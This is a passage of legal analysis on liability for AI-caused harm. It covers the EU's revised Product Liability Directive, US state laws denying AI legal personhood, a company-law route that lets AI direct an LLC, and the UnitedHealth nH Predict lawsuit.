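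The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for some harms caused by defective products, which means that claimants don't have to prove fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge whether it is defective. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

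The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only human beings can claim under it. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could claim, but the refused bakers would have to rely on national law because the directive does not impose liability for pure financial loss or discrimination alone.

Some legislatures have ruled out making an AI system itself legally responsible. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. By contrast, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to explore a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which could make them liable for damage they caused. List sees some merit in a limited status of this kind, because companies could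 not do their work without the right to own property, make contracts and sue, and the same may become true of AI systems.

Laws that deny personhood to AI may have less effect than their wording suggests. In Bayern's method, the LLC is the legal person, and the AI system only determines what the LLC does. A statute that denied personhood to AI but did not change company law would therefore leave his four steps available, although a court might take it as evidence that legislators would disapprove of them. A state could block the method by requiring every LLC to have a human with real power to overrule the software. Requiring a human member in name only would not be enough, as the LLC with 1,000 powerless members shows.

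Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, report that the families of deceased patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, saying that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision about coverage. A law like AB 316 would not bar that defence, because the defence attributes the decisions to people rather than to the algorithm.

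The families also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. On these figures, fewer than ten of every 1,000 patients denied coverage would have appealed and about nine in ten of those would have won, leaving more than 990 denials that nobody reviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. But if a company sees nearly every challenged decision overturned and does not check the others, Bant could treat that inaction as evidence of what the company is willing to accept.

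In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law took precedence over them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would decide on coverage. Killoran and Park described the case as ongoing in April 2026. To win on the contracts, the families have to show who or what made the decisions, but not what UnitedHealth intended.
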